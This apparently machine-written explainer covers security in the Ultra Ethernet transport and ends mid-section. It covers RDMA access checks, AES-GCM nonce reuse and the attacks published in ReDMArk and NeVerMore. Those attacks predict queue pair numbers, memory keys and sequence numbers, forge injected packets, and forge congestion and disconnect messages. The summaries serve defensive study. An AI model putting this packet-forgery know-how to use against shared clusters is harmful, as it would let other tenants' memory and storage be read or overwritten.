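# Job-scoped secure domains and encryption in the Ultra Ethernet transport

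## Jobs, remote memory access and the Ultra Ethernet transport

Ultra Ethernet is an open networking standard for the clusters that train AI models and run scientific simulations. Its core protocol, the Ultra Ethernet Transport (UET), lets a network adapter in one machine read and write the memory of another. The standard also defines an optional security layer that encrypts and authenticates UET traffic within a group of network endpoints that share a secret key. In the simplest arrangement, the group consists of one job's endpoints.

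### Jobs and remote memory access

A job is one parallel program whose processes run on many machines at once, such as a training run for a large language model. During training, each accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) handles its share of the data or the model and repeatedly exchanges partial results with the others. A common exchange is the allreduce, in which every participant contributes numbers and receives the combined result. Accelerators do no useful work while they wait for that result, so a slow network leaves expensive hardware idle. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Silberstein, 2026) describes training that spans hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

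The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.1* (2025) calls each process of a job a rank and numbers the ranks from zero. An endpoint ("fabric endpoint" or FEP in the specification) is the part of a network adapter that implements UET under one IP address. If a job has 16,384 ranks on 2,048 machines with four endpoints each, every machine runs eight of the ranks and every endpoint serves two. Ranks of other jobs, perhaps belonging to other users, can run on the same machine, so one endpoint may carry the traffic of several jobs. A 24-bit number in the packet, the JobID, identifies the job.

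On an ordinary server, arriving packets pass through the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel applies firewall rules, works out which program should receive the data and copies it into that program's memory. If the data is encrypted, software on the processor usually decrypts it. All this takes processor time, and a fast network leaves very little for each packet. Ultra Ethernet is designed for links of 400 gigabits a second and more, according to *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), an overview by people who wrote the specification. With 4,096 bytes of data in each packet, a 400-gigabit link delivers about 12 million packets a second, so a single 3-gigahertz processor core would have about 250 clock cycles for each one.

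Remote direct memory access (RDMA) takes the processor out of this path. Before any data moves, a program registers a region of its memory with the local adapter and obtains a memory key, a number that identifies the region and is not used for encryption. The program sends this key to its partners. To write to the region, a partner sends the key, a position within the region and the data. The receiving adapter looks up the region, checks that the request is allowed and writes the data to memory. The program that owns the memory may learn of the write only afterwards.

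RDMA gains much of its speed by bypassing the kernel, where operators usually put their security checks. A firewall or encryption library running on the processor cannot stop an RDMA packet, because the adapter has already acted on it, so the checks have to be in the adapter. In the older protocols, these checks rely largely on a few numbers in the packet header, which security researchers have guessed or forged.

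### InfiniBand and RoCEv2

The two established RDMA protocols, InfiniBand and RoCE, share a transport. InfiniBand was designed more than 25 years ago as a complete network with its own switches and adapters. RoCE ("RDMA over Converged Ethernet") runs InfiniBand's transport over Ethernet. Its current version, RoCEv2, puts that transport inside IP packets so that ordinary data-centre routers can forward them.

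Hoefler and colleagues attribute RoCE's performance problems to its use of InfiniBand's transport over Ethernet with few changes. That transport requires a network that delivers every packet in order, but Ethernet switches drop packets when their buffers fill. Operators prevent these drops with priority flow control, in which a congested switch signals its neighbours to pause. The pauses spread from switch to switch and delay traffic bound for uncongested destinations. In-order delivery also limits the choice among a large cluster's many paths. *Ultra Ethernet*, from Tom's Hardware, lists a lack of embedded security among RoCEv2's other shortcomings.

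RoCEv2 is still in active use, and companies continue to extend it. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Wang, 2026) presents a protocol that builds on RoCEv2 for large-scale training and spreads packets over many paths. *MetaRoCE* (Srinivasan, Spring and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta's own RDMA transport for AI clusters. The IETF's *AI Fabric Bench* (2026), a draft of test procedures, covers both RoCEv2 and UET. An operator who wants encrypted RDMA may well be running a RoCE network with no UET hardware.

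### The consortium and its specification

Ultra Ethernet began in early 2022 as a project called HiPER, with AMD, Broadcom, HPE, Intel and Microsoft as the first participants. Hoefler and colleagues recall that at the first face-to-face meeting, in September 2022, some participants wanted to standardize an existing variant of RoCE, while others wanted a new protocol. By January 2023 the group had settled on a new transport that would combine features from supercomputing with security and congestion techniques from data centres. The founders, who now included Arista, Cisco, Eviden and Meta, announced the Ultra Ethernet Consortium in July 2023. It works under the Linux Foundation and had more than 100 member companies by the end of 2024.

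The consortium published version 1.0, a 562-page document, on 11 June 2025. The release statement, *UEC Launches Spec 1.0 Transforming Ethernet for AI and HPC at Scale* (Meanor, 2025), advertised "Modern RDMA for Ethernet and IP" and a design that scales to millions of endpoints. Four more versions have followed.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11 June 2025 | First public release |
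| 1.0.1 | 5 September 2025 | Editorial clarifications and one congestion-control fix |
| 1.0.2 | January 2026 | Congestion-control corrections and editorial clarifications |
| 1.0.3 | 16 July 2026 | Corrections to packet delivery and to the link and physical layers; support for 200 gigabits a second per lane |
| 1.1 | 12 October 2026 | Short-range networks between accelerators, calculations inside switches, programmable congestion control |

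The Ultra Ethernet Consortium dates version 1.0.2 to 28 January in its list of versions but to 21 January in its *Release Notes* (2026) for version 1.0.3. Those notes contain one item on the security sublayer, which clarifies how endpoints create a mask for the nonce (explained below) in one of the key modes. The consortium classes its clarifications as having no effect on how the protocol behaves, so an adapter built to the security chapter of 1.0.2 should need no change as a result.

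Version 1.1 makes larger changes. According to Kerner (2026), in *Ultra Ethernet 1.1 extends the specification to scale-up networks*, its additions include a profile for the short links between neighbouring accelerators and a function that lets switches carry out an allreduce on behalf of the endpoints. The Russian trade publisher Открытые системы, in *Ultra Ethernet становится технологией серверных межсоединений* (2026), reports the consortium's estimate that this function halves the traffic of a large allreduce, with each endpoint sending one gigabyte instead of two for a one-gigabyte result. Открытые системы mentions no change to the security sublayer. There is still some tension between the allreduce function and encryption, because a switch has to read numbers to add them, and ordinary encryption between endpoints is meant to prevent switches from reading the data.

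### The four sublayers of UET

UET runs on top of IP, usually inside UDP packets addressed to port 4793 (RoCEv2 uses 4791). The specification divides UET into four sublayers.

- The semantics sublayer turns a program's requests (send this message, write to that buffer) into UET operations and carries them out at the receiving end. It also uses the JobID to decide whether a request may touch a given buffer.
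- The packet delivery sublayer numbers packets, acknowledges them and resends those that the network has lost. It offers both ordered and unordered delivery.
- The congestion management sublayer limits how much data a sender may have in flight and spreads packets over the available paths.
- The Transport Security Sublayer (TSS) encrypts the headers of the semantics and packet delivery sublayers together with the data, and authenticates the packet's IP addresses as well.

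Two design choices that help performance also make the fourth sublayer matter more than it would in a slower protocol that exchanges more messages. First, UET needs no handshake in its basic form. The first packet to arrive creates the state the receiver needs, so data can flow at full rate immediately. Second, every packet of a write carries the complete address of its target memory, including the JobID, process number, memory key and offset, so the adapter can place packets in any order. As a result, a single forged packet with the right numbers could contain everything an adapter needs to overwrite memory.

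Hoefler and colleagues write that because the JobID authorizes access, a trusted entity has to assign it and TSS has to protect it from manipulation in the network. Without TSS, the JobID is a readable number that anyone able to inject crafted packets into the network can copy.

TSS is optional. A cluster can run UET without encryption, so a product that supports Ultra Ethernet may not include TSS or have it switched on. TSS adds a header of 12 or 16 bytes and an integrity tag of 16 bytes, together less than one percent of a packet that carries 4,096 bytes of data. The tag can also replace UET's four-byte checksum, since it detects accidental damage far more reliably.

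### Keys, tags and nonces

Suppose endpoint A wants to send the four bits 1011 to endpoint B. Both endpoints hold the same secret key, a random 256-bit number. The key is called symmetric because the same number encrypts and decrypts the data.

UET's default cipher is AES-GCM. Endpoint A feeds the key and a nonce, a value that it must never use again with that key, into the AES algorithm. (The specification calls the nonce an initialization vector, or IV.) Out comes a string of bits that looks random to anyone without the key, say 0110. Endpoint A then combines this keystream with the data by exclusive or, written ⊕, which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ:

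1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101

The packet carries 1101. Endpoint B has the key and can work out the nonce, so it produces the same keystream and reverses the step: 1101 ⊕ 0110 = 1011.

This encryption hides the data but doesn't protect it from tampering. Without knowing the key, an attacker on the path can flip the first bit of 1101, which makes endpoint B decrypt 0011. AES-GCM therefore also computes an integrity tag from the key, the nonce and the encrypted data. The UET specification calls this 128-bit tag the integrity check value (ICV). Endpoint B recomputes the tag and discards the packet if the result differs from the tag it received. The combination of encryption and an integrity tag is called authenticated encryption.

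Switches must read a packet's destination address to forward it, so endpoint A leaves the address unencrypted but includes it in the calculation of the tag. If the address is changed, the check at endpoint B fails. The specification calls such data additional authentication data. Operators who want to monitor their network can leave more of the packet readable in this way, but this leaks more information. The tag does not cover the marks that switches use to signal congestion, because switches must be free to change them along the way.

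Now let endpoint A make a mistake and encrypt a second message, 0010, with the same key and the same nonce. The keystream is again 0110, and the packet carries 0100. An eavesdropper combines the two encrypted messages:

1101 ⊕ 0100 = 1001 = 1011 ⊕ 0010

The keystream has cancelled out, leaving the combination of the two original messages. An eavesdropper who knows or can guess one of them can recover the other. Guessing is often easy because much of what computers send is predictable.

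The damage to the tag is worse. In simplified form, AES-GCM computes

tag = f(H, packet) ⊕ m(key, nonce)

where H is a secret number that depends only on the key, f is a polynomial in H whose coefficients come from the packet, and m is a mask that depends on the key and the nonce. Two packets with the same key and nonce have the same mask. Combining their tags cancels the mask and leaves an equation in which H is the only unknown. For packets of about 4,000 bytes the equation has at most a few hundred solutions, and a little more traffic singles out the right one. With H in hand, the attacker can take any packet sent under that key, recover its mask, alter the contents and compute a tag that endpoint B will accept. One repeated nonce can thus end the protection against forgery for as long as the key stays in use.

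Sharing a key makes it easier to repeat a nonce by accident. If a thousand endpoints encrypt with one key and each numbers its packets from 1, their first packets could all use the same nonce, even though no single endpoint has used a nonce twice. Hoefler and colleagues therefore call avoiding repeated nonces across the whole group a key part of the protocol's design.

One tool for this is a key derivation function (KDF), which produces a new key from an existing key and some further input. The same inputs always give the same new key, but nobody can work backwards from it to the original. Endpoint A might encrypt with KDF(K, "A") and endpoint B with KDF(K, "B"), where K is the key that the group shares. Both can then count from 1 because their keys differ. They do not have to send each other the new keys, since endpoint B, for example, can compute endpoint A's key from K and the name "A".

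Every other member of the group can also derive endpoint A's key, so a hostile member can encrypt a packet with it and attach a correct tag. The tag proves that the sender holds the group's key but doesn't identify the sender. Choosing who belongs to the group, which Ultra Ethernet calls a secure domain, is therefore a security decision.

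## How attackers get past the access checks in InfiniBand and RoCE

InfiniBand and RoCE adapters check numbers in each packet's header, but none of these numbers is a cryptographic secret, so a forged packet with the right numbers passes every check. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) found that attackers can often guess them. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) then showed that one user of a machine could send packets into another user's connection, even when IPsec, a general protocol for encrypting IP traffic, protected the link between the machines.

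### The numbers that an adapter checks

Before two programs can use RDMA, each creates a queue pair (a send queue and a receive queue) on its adapter, which assigns the pair a 24-bit number. The programs then exchange their queue pair numbers, starting sequence numbers, memory keys and buffer addresses. A presentation at the Netdev conference on Linux networking shows this exchange over an ordinary TCP connection. *Bedrock* (Xing, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the usual RDMA libraries do not encrypt the exchange, although an application can substitute a secure one.

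Suppose a program on machine A now writes to a buffer on machine B. The adapter in machine B checks the packet in this order:

1. It recomputes the checksums to detect accidental damage.
2. It looks for an open connection that matches the packet's destination queue pair number and the sender's network address.
3. It compares the packet's 24-bit sequence number with the one it expects next.
4. It looks up the 32-bit memory key (the "rkey") and checks that this connection may use the memory region and that the target address lies inside it.

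The adapter then writes the data to memory. The checksum algorithm is public, so an attacker who alters a packet can compute a new checksum. The other numbers are sent unencrypted, so anyone who can read the traffic can copy them.

The permission in the last step depends on a protection domain, a group into which a program places queue pairs and memory regions. A queue pair can reach only the regions in its own domain. A server could therefore give each client a separate domain, so that a memory key stolen from one client would be useless over another client's connection. However, the adapter finds the domain only from the queue pair number in the packet, so an attacker who forges that number gets the domain's permissions.

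According to Xing and colleagues, Rothenberger and colleagues found that many open-source RDMA systems put all their connections in a single domain. Xing and colleagues then checked 13 publicly available systems and found that none used memory windows, a finer control that can restrict access to one queue pair.

Operators can also divide the network itself. Each InfiniBand packet carries a 16-bit partition key, and an adapter drops packets whose partition key is not in its table. The subnet manager, the service that configures the network, fills in that table. On Ethernet, operators can use virtual LANs (VLANs), which mark each frame with a 12-bit number that limits where switches can forward it. A partition key is not an encryption key, and an observer can read both it and the VLAN number.

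These labels still provide some protection when trusted equipment enforces them. If a switch assigns the VLAN according to the port through which a frame arrives, a machine cannot join another VLAN by writing a different number. But this only separates groups of machines, so two users who share an adapter, an IP address and a VLAN get no protection from each other. Someone with access to a cable between switches can also insert frames with whatever label the next switch accepts.

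Central assignment can also be weaker than it looks. In InfiniBand, the subnet manager assigns each adapter port its local address, but Taranov and colleagues found that a machine's administrator could also change it locally, which engineers had generally believed was impossible. The subnet manager restored the correct address, but sometimes took several seconds, long enough for the administrator to begin sending forged packets. This experiment involved addresses, and partition keys may behave differently.

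### How ReDMArk's attackers guessed the numbers

An attacker who cannot read the traffic has to guess the queue pair number, sequence number and memory key. If all three were random, there would be 2^(24+24+32) = 2^80 combinations, or about 10^24, far too many to try. ReDMArk investigated how much less random these values are in real adapters and programs.

Rothenberger and colleagues considered four kinds of attacker:

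- a client that can open ordinary RDMA connections to a server but has no administrative rights
- an administrator of another machine, who can also craft packets with any headers
- an attacker who controls part of the network
- an attacker who has planted malware in a program and uses RDMA to remove data from its machine

In a workshop talk, Taranov (2021) reported ten vulnerabilities, six implemented attacks and eight mitigations from the study. Taranov and Rothenberger list the vulnerabilities and attacks alongside the code they released. Six of the vulnerabilities make numbers or addresses easier to predict: memory keys with little randomness, a key generator that starts from a fixed state, one key generator for all protection domains, memory regions at consecutive addresses, queue pair numbers that count upwards, and fixed starting sequence numbers. The other four are missing encryption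 and authentication, the use of a single protection domain, poor attack detection, and implicit on-demand paging, which lets a program expose its whole address space at once.

The tests covered adapters from Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA) and Broadcom. Xing and colleagues give these results:

| Number | Length | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Queue pair number | 24 bits | Adapters add one for each new queue pair |
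| Memory key | 32 bits | Broadcom adapters add 256 for each new key; other weaknesses include fixed starting values |
| Sequence number | 24 bits | Many programs use a fixed starting value; an attacker can try every value in 10 seconds with a Mellanox adapter and 23 seconds with a Broadcom one |

A client whose queue pair on the server has the number 500 can infer that lower numbers probably belong to connections other clients opened earlier. If a Broadcom adapter has just issued a memory key of 51,200, the previous one was probably 50,944. Guessing memory addresses adds little difficulty because, according to Xing and colleagues, the randomization that operating systems normally apply to a program's memory layout does not cover memory exposed through RDMA.

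An attacker who has predicted the other values only has to guess the sequence number, which has 2^24 (about 16.8 million) possible values. A wrong guess has almost no consequences for the attacker, because the adapter drops the packet without notifying the application. By comparison, TCP has 32-bit sequence numbers, and the operating system chooses a random starting value.

Vendors could make blind guessing much harder by generating all these numbers at random, but that would not stop an attacker who can read the traffic. It also would not stop replay, in which an attacker records a genuine packet and sends it again later. With 4,096 bytes of data per packet, a connection that filled a 400-gigabit link would use up all its sequence numbers in about 1.4 seconds. The numbers would then repeat, and a recorded packet's number could match the next one due.

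The six implemented attacks have different requirements. To inject a packet from another machine, the attacker has to forge the packet's headers, which takes administrative rights. Reading another client's memory can be simpler if the server uses one protection domain for all clients. A client can then open its own legitimate connection and present a memory key that belongs to someone else. It only has to guess that key, because the network address, queue pair number and sequence number are all genuine.

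Three attacks damage availability. An attacker can send a malformed request that makes the adapter shut down a victim's connection. An attacker can also open so many connections that none are left for others. The tested adapters supported 32,707 queue pairs on Broadcom and 261,359 on Mellanox, far fewer than a 24-bit number allows. Finally, an attacker can flood an adapter with valid requests. One or two attacking machines cut other clients' read throughput by a factor of eight to ten.

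In the sixth attack, malware exposes a program's memory and a remote machine reads it. The victim's processor takes no part in the reads, so its ordinary logs contain no record of them. Stronger authentication would not necessarily help, because the malware already runs inside a program that has permission to use the network.

### How NeVerMore's local user forged packets

ReDMArk's injection tool needed administrative rights. NeVerMore removed that requirement for an attacker on the same machine as the victim. This attacker, which the paper calls a "local user", has an ordinary account, shares the victim's physical adapter, and cannot eavesdrop on the victim's connection. Such users are common in private clusters.

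With TCP, the operating system keeps the two users' sockets separate and does not let ordinary users write raw packets. An RDMA program sends its requests directly to the adapter, which offers no raw packet interface either, so engineers had thought it impossible to forge native InfiniBand packets. Taranov and colleagues forged them by combining two weaknesses.

One weakness is that an RDMA packet on a reliable connection contains the destination's queue pair number but not the sender's, since each side learns the other's number during setup. The other is that none of the tested adapters prevented a user from creating a second queue pair with the same destination as another user's connection. Both queue pairs then send packets with the same source address and destination number, so the receiver cannot tell which queue pair sent a packet.

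The attacker still has to supply a valid queue pair number and sequence number. The researchers examined 31 adapters of five models, three from Mellanox and two from Broadcom. Every model assigned queue pair numbers in order, starting from a fixed value between 16 and 1,536 after a restart. On a 25-gigabit Mellanox ConnectX-6 Dx, the attack tool tried all 16.8 million sequence numbers in 1.6 seconds. A complete pass returns the receiver's counter to where it began, so the victim's connection can continue normally.

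The researchers used such packets to attack NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol that gives machines access to solid-state drives elsewhere on the network. They tested the Linux kernel's implementation and SPDK, a storage toolkit that runs outside the kernel. In both, an ordinary user could overwrite blocks on a remote drive without going through the file system and its permissions. In a separate attack on SPDK, the user wrote false data into a client's receive buffer. When the genuine data arrived, the adapter discarded it as a duplicate because the forged packet had already used the same sequence number. The client therefore read the false data, although the drive still held the correct contents.

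The Linux driver resisted this second attack much better than SPDK because it registers memory only for the short time that a transfer needs it. SPDK registers its buffers once, at a predictable address, and keeps using one memory key. The Linux driver's next memory key was also predictable, since it was the last one plus one, but an attacker had little time to use it. Taranov and colleagues still considered an attack possible in specific circumstances.

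### Why IPsec did not stop the local user

An administrator sets up IPsec for a pair of IP addresses, and the adapter then encrypts all RoCE packets between them, whichever user sent them. Neither the victim nor the local attacker knows the key, but the attacker doesn't need it because the adapter encrypts a forged packet like a genuine one and adds a valid integrity tag. The receiving adapter verifies the tag, decrypts the packet and finds the expected numbers inside.

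The cryptography works throughout, correctly proving that the packet came from the right machine, but it doesn't identify which user on that machine sent it. When Taranov and colleagues tried ReDMArk's older tool on the same protected link, it failed because it builds packets through the operating system, where the IPsec policy could detect and drop them.

The researchers also considered a "remote administrator", who controls another machine and can craft packets there but cannot eavesdrop. They judged which of seven attacks on storage traffic would work for each attacker:

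| Attack | Local user, with or without IPsec | Remote administrator, no IPsec | Remote administrator, IPsec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a storage request | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forge a storage response | Yes | Yes | No |
| Corrupt memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use up local connections | Yes | No | No |
| Forge a congestion notice | No | Yes | No |
| Forge a disconnect request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Break a connection with an invalid packet | Yes | Yes | No |

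IPsec was therefore worthwhile against the remote administrator, whose successful attacks fell from six to one. It made no difference to the local user.

An attacker can nearly stop a connection by forging congestion notices, the unprotected control messages a receiver normally sends to make the sender slow down. Forging one requires only the victim's queue pair number. In the researchers' test, forged notices cut a connection's throughput from 2,713 megabytes a second to 0.04.

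The disconnect attack got past IPsec because it targeted the RDMA connection manager, a kernel service that accepts messages from any RDMA program on the network. The service uses 32-bit connection keys to recognize genuine requests. It derives these keys from one random starting value and a counter, so an attacker who has a recent key can work out the ones near it. The researchers demonstrated the attack across the network with keys captured from traffic. On a machine where they could log in, they could find the keys within an hour without capturing any. Applications close the connection because they trust the forged message, which doesn't break the connection by itself.

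The local attacks require the attacker and victim to share an adapter without virtualization to separate them. An operator can keep out hostile local users by giving each customer whole machines, at least until someone compromises an account. This is less practical where several users' jobs share a machine.

### What vendors could fix

The researchers notified Mellanox, Broadcom, Intel and the NVMe standard's working group before submitting *NeVerMore*. Vendors responded to the attack that uses up local connections by pointing them to the RDMA controller, an existing Linux feature that lets an administrator limit each group of processes, though few administrators knew about it.

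Injection is harder to fix. Vendors could change their firmware to reject a second local queue pair with the same destination, but Taranov and colleagues warn that this check could slow connection setup and might let a user discover other people's connections by trial and error. They prefer to add the sender's queue pair number to every packet, which would add four bytes and require a protocol change. The adapter, rather than the user, would have to write that number, and this alone would not stop an administrator who can craft the whole packet.

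In Bedrock, Xing and colleagues programmed switches to check that packets with a given IP address enter the network through the right port. A remote attacker can copy an IP address but cannot easily send from the victim's port. For users on the same machine, Bedrock also tracks which process owns each queue pair. The system requires programmable switches or adapters. It also assumes the network is trustworthy, so it does not protect against an attacker who controls a switch.

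More recent publications still describe RoCE's basic design as insecure. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which presents an open implementation of RoCEv2, notes that the protocol exposes headers and data, and it cites the earlier attacks as evidence that the protocol's checks are insufficient. According to *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025), a valid memory key and address are enough to read or write remote memory. It suggests precautions such as short-lived keys and a separate protection domain for each customer. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) extends the work on resource exhaustion to containers, and *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) again lists the lack of built-in encryption as a gap.

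These publications support the conclusion about the protocol, but they do not show whether current adapters still generate predictable numbers. The measurements in ReDMArk and NeVerMore date from 2021 and 2022, and a vendor could have changed its number generators since then. An operator who depends on unpredictable memory keys would need to test the adapter and firmware in use.

### What a native design must supply

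Taken together, the attacks give a list of requirements for an RDMA protocol with security built in:

- Every packet needs an integrity tag that depends on a secret key, and the adapter has to check the tag before it reads or writes memory.
- The tag must cover the sender's address and the numbers that select the job, connection and memory region, as well as the data.
- Encryption must hide memory keys and target addresses, so that an observer cannot copy them into other requests.
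- Packets need a counter that does not repeat while a key is in use, so that the receiver can reject recorded packets.
- Acknowledgements, congestion notices and messages that open or close connections need protection too.
- Programs must receive their keys and connection details over a channel that is itself secure.
- Trusted software or hardware must control which identity each local process can put in its packets. Otherwise the adapter will encrypt a local user's forgery, as it did with IPsec. Ultra Ethernet's answer is to have a trusted service tie each process to its JobID.

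## Adding encryption to RDMA from outside

An operator who runs RoCE today can meet some of these requirements without replacing the transport. MACsec encrypts traffic on each cable, and IPsec encrypts it between each pair of machines. Google's PSP gives every connection its own key, and the research design sRDMA adds keys to RDMA's queue pairs. Bedrock, the switch-based filter described above, uses no encryption. These options differ mainly in how many keys an adapter must hold and in whether a key belongs to a cable, a machine, a connection or a job.

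### MACsec on each link

MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames between two directly connected devices, such as an adapter and the switch it plugs into. The switch decrypts each frame, works out where to send it and encrypts it again with the key for the next cable. Each switch can therefore read the packets it forwards, so an operator has to trust every device on the path, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* points out. The article comes from Rambus, which sells hardware designs for MACsec, IPsec and TSS and recommends combining all three.

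With MACsec, an adapter with one cable needs keys for only one link, however many machines it communicates with. But MACsec uses the same key for all frames that leave a machine by the same cable, whichever job they belong to, so it would not have stopped the local user in NeVerMore.

In *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs*, Inavolu and Hasan (2026) apply MACsec to RoCEv2. Their example is a language model service in which one server processes the user's prompt and another generates the answer. The first server computes intermediate results from the prompt, called the KV cache, and sends them to the second.

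Inavolu and Hasan move the RDMA work to a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system. Software on the DPU copies the data from the host, builds the RoCEv2 packets and passes them to a hardware block that applies MACsec. An extension to Kubernetes, the software that assigns programs to machines, lets a program request a machine that offers both RDMA and MACsec.

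The presentation describes the encryption as running at line rate but gives no measurements. Even if the encryption hardware keeps up with the link, the software that builds the packets may not. Inavolu and Hasan also list a rogue switch among the threats to the KV cache. MACsec prevents someone who taps a cable from reading the traffic, but a rogue switch at the end of an encrypted link can read it because the switch holds that link's key.

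MACsec can still be useful alongside TSS. It prevents anyone tapping a cable from reading the IP addresses, which TSS leaves unencrypted, and it protects traffic that doesn't use UET.

### IPsec between each pair of machines

IPsec works between two IP addresses, so the switches along the way can forward packets without the key. The two machines set up a security association for each direction, containing a key, an identifier and a packet counter. The counter lets the receiver reject packets that an attacker has recorded and resent; RoCE's sequence numbers are too short to do this reliably. In the configuration in NVIDIA's *IPsec Full Offload*, the administrator defines these associations and the matching traffic rules.

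IPsec support for RDMA is fairly recent. In July 2020, *sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues) reported that IPsec still did not support RDMA. Two years later, Diamond tested the two together in a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Securing InfiniBand Networks with End-Point Encryption* (2022), using workstations connected through NVIDIA BlueField-2 adapters with 100-gigabit links. The adapters encrypted RoCEv2 traffic at nearly 86 gigabits a second, only slightly slower than they carried it unencrypted.

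The same adapters were much slower at encrypting ordinary Ethernet traffic. Throughput fell from about 99 gigabits a second without encryption to less than 5 with IPsec, because the packets had to pass through the kernel to reach the encryption hardware. When Diamond encrypted traffic in software on the adapter's own processor cores, throughput peaked at just under 10 gigabits a second. Encryption in hardware is therefore fast only if the rest of the packet's path is in hardware too. The tests were point-to-point, so they do not show how an adapter performs with thousands of security associations.

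Native InfiniBand and the first version of RoCE cannot use IPsec because their packets have no IP addresses. RoCEv2 can use it, but IPsec does not distinguish between jobs that share an address. The local user in NeVerMore exploited this gap. An operator could give each job its own address on every machine, but this would require more security associations.

### PSP and keys for each connection

Google wanted separate keys for individual connections because many tenants share its machines. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh (2022), in *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source*, explain why IPsec did not suit this purpose. Google needed adapters that could support millions of live TCP connections and 100,000 new ones a second. If an adapter stores 256 bytes for each direction of a connection, ten million connections take

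10,000,000 × 2 × 256 bytes ≈ 5 gigabytes

which was far more than an affordable adapter could hold. IPsec also had no way to assign a key to a single TCP connection.

Google's alternative, PSP (the "PSP Security Protocol"), avoids storing keys at the receiver. Suppose endpoint A wants to send data to endpoint B:

1. Endpoint B's adapter generates a secret device key, which software cannot read. (Google calls it the master key.)
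2. For the new connection, the adapter chooses an identifier called a security parameter index (SPI) and derives a connection key from the device key and the SPI.
3. Endpoint B sends the SPI and the connection key to endpoint A over a channel that is already secure, such as a TLS connection.
4. Endpoint A encrypts its packets with the connection key and writes the SPI in each packet's header.
5. Endpoint B's adapter reads the SPI, derives the same key again and decrypts the packet.

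Data in the other direction uses a key derived from endpoint A's device key. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*, the receiver needs the same amount of memory however many connections it has. The sender must store a key for each connection, but it can keep these keys in ordinary memory and give the adapter the right one with each packet. A short delay in fetching a key does little harm before a packet is sent, but at the receiver, where packets keep arriving, it could cause the adapter to drop some.

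The adapter usually replaces its device key once a day. It keeps the previous one so that existing connections continue to work, and a bit in the packet header shows which key applies. Applications have to reconnect before the next replacement.

PSP can also separate users on one machine. Linux ties each SPI to one TCP connection and drops that connection's packets if they carry a different SPI. Packets that a local user sent to someone else's connection would carry the wrong SPI, so the receiver would reject them. However, Linux supports PSP only for TCP, so an RDMA transport would need its own version of this check.

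Software encryption used to take about 0.7 percent of Google's total processing power, and Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh report that PSP hardware saves 0.5 percent. That saving comes from ordinary data-centre traffic and does not show how PSP affects RDMA speed.

### What Falcon shows about connection keys

Google's Falcon is a hardware transport that carries RDMA and storage traffic and can run over PSP or IPsec. According to a Netdev talk description, it encrypts all of this data separately for each connection. Singhvi, Dukkipati and colleagues evaluated it on a 200-gigabit Intel card in *Falcon* (2025).

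One experiment tested what happens when an adapter has too many connections to keep their state on the chip. Two machines exchanged eight-byte reads over randomly chosen connections, which forced the adapter to keep fetching connection state from slower memory. With more than 100,000 connections, latency on an NVIDIA ConnectX-7 adapter roughly tripled. Falcon avoided this increase because it had a larger second cache and a faster path to memory.

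The result shows that an RDMA adapter can manage the transport state of about 100,000 connections. It doesn't show how encrypting them affects latency and throughput, since the main evaluation compares Falcon with RoCE and software transports, not with an unencrypted Falcon. Google's production use of PSP is better evidence that connection keys can scale, but it comes mainly from TCP. Together, the two pieces of evidence suggest that connection keys for RDMA are practical at this scale.

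Singhvi and colleagues note that Falcon uses memory on the adapter to keep many connections open, while UET creates temporary state when an endpoint needs it. A key for every connection suits Falcon because the adapter already stores state for each connection, but in UET it would reintroduce long-lived state that the transport otherwise avoids.

### sRDMA and Bedrock

Taranov and colleagues designed sRDMA two years before they published NeVerMore. sRDMA changes RDMA itself, so it also works on native InfiniBand. The application installs a key on a queue pair and chooses whether the adapter authenticates only the headers, authenticates the whole packet, or also encrypts the data. The security header takes 16 bytes, compared with the team's estimate of 32 for IPsec.

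RDMA's 24-bit sequence numbers repeat too quickly to serve as nonces, so each sRDMA adapter keeps a 64-bit counter but sends only its lowest 24 bits. Because RDMA packets arrive in order, the receiver can work out the other 40 bits and use the full number as the nonce.

sRDMA also lets the application install one key for a protection domain instead of one for each connection, an option that resembles Ultra Ethernet's group key. Both ends derive each connection's key from the domain's key, the adapters' addresses and the queue pair numbers. For 10,000 connections with 16-byte keys, this reduces key storage from 160 kilobytes to 16 bytes. The adapter still needs 100 kilobytes for packet counters, at ten bytes per connection. Torsten Hoefler, one of sRDMA's designers, later co-wrote the overview of Ultra Ethernet.

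Taranov and colleagues built their prototype on Broadcom cards with eight Arm processor cores and some support for cryptography. The host sent unprotected data to its card, which secured each packet and forwarded it to the card in the other machine. This added work that an adapter with sRDMA built in would not do, so the prototype's speed is not a good estimate of how fast such an adapter would be.

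Bedrock runs its checks in the switch next to the server. When users share a machine, a monitor in the sender's kernel replaces the destination queue pair number with the sender's own during connection setup. The switch then looks up that number and writes the real destination into each packet, so a user cannot direct packets to another user's queue pair by choosing its number.

Xing and colleagues tested Bedrock with 25-gigabit adapters and a programmable switch. Setting up a connection took 7.11 milliseconds with Bedrock and 7.04 without it. In a standard database benchmark, requests took 3.2 percent longer on average and throughput fell by 1.0 percent. When they ran the same checks on a programmable network card, throughput fell by as much as 53 percent.

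Bedrock can also stop some attacks that encryption alone does not. In the tests, it limited how many queue pairs each user could open, detected attempts to infer another client's memory accesses from timing, and logged remote reads that bypassed the server's processor. The switch has to read queue pair numbers and memory addresses to do this, so encrypting those fields between the endpoints disables most of Bedrock's checks.

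### Counting keys for 10,000 endpoints

Suppose a job uses 10,000 endpoints and each one exchanges data with all the others. Some AI models, such as mixture-of-experts models, produce this kind of traffic because they send each piece of input to a few specialized parts of the model, which may be on any machine in the job.

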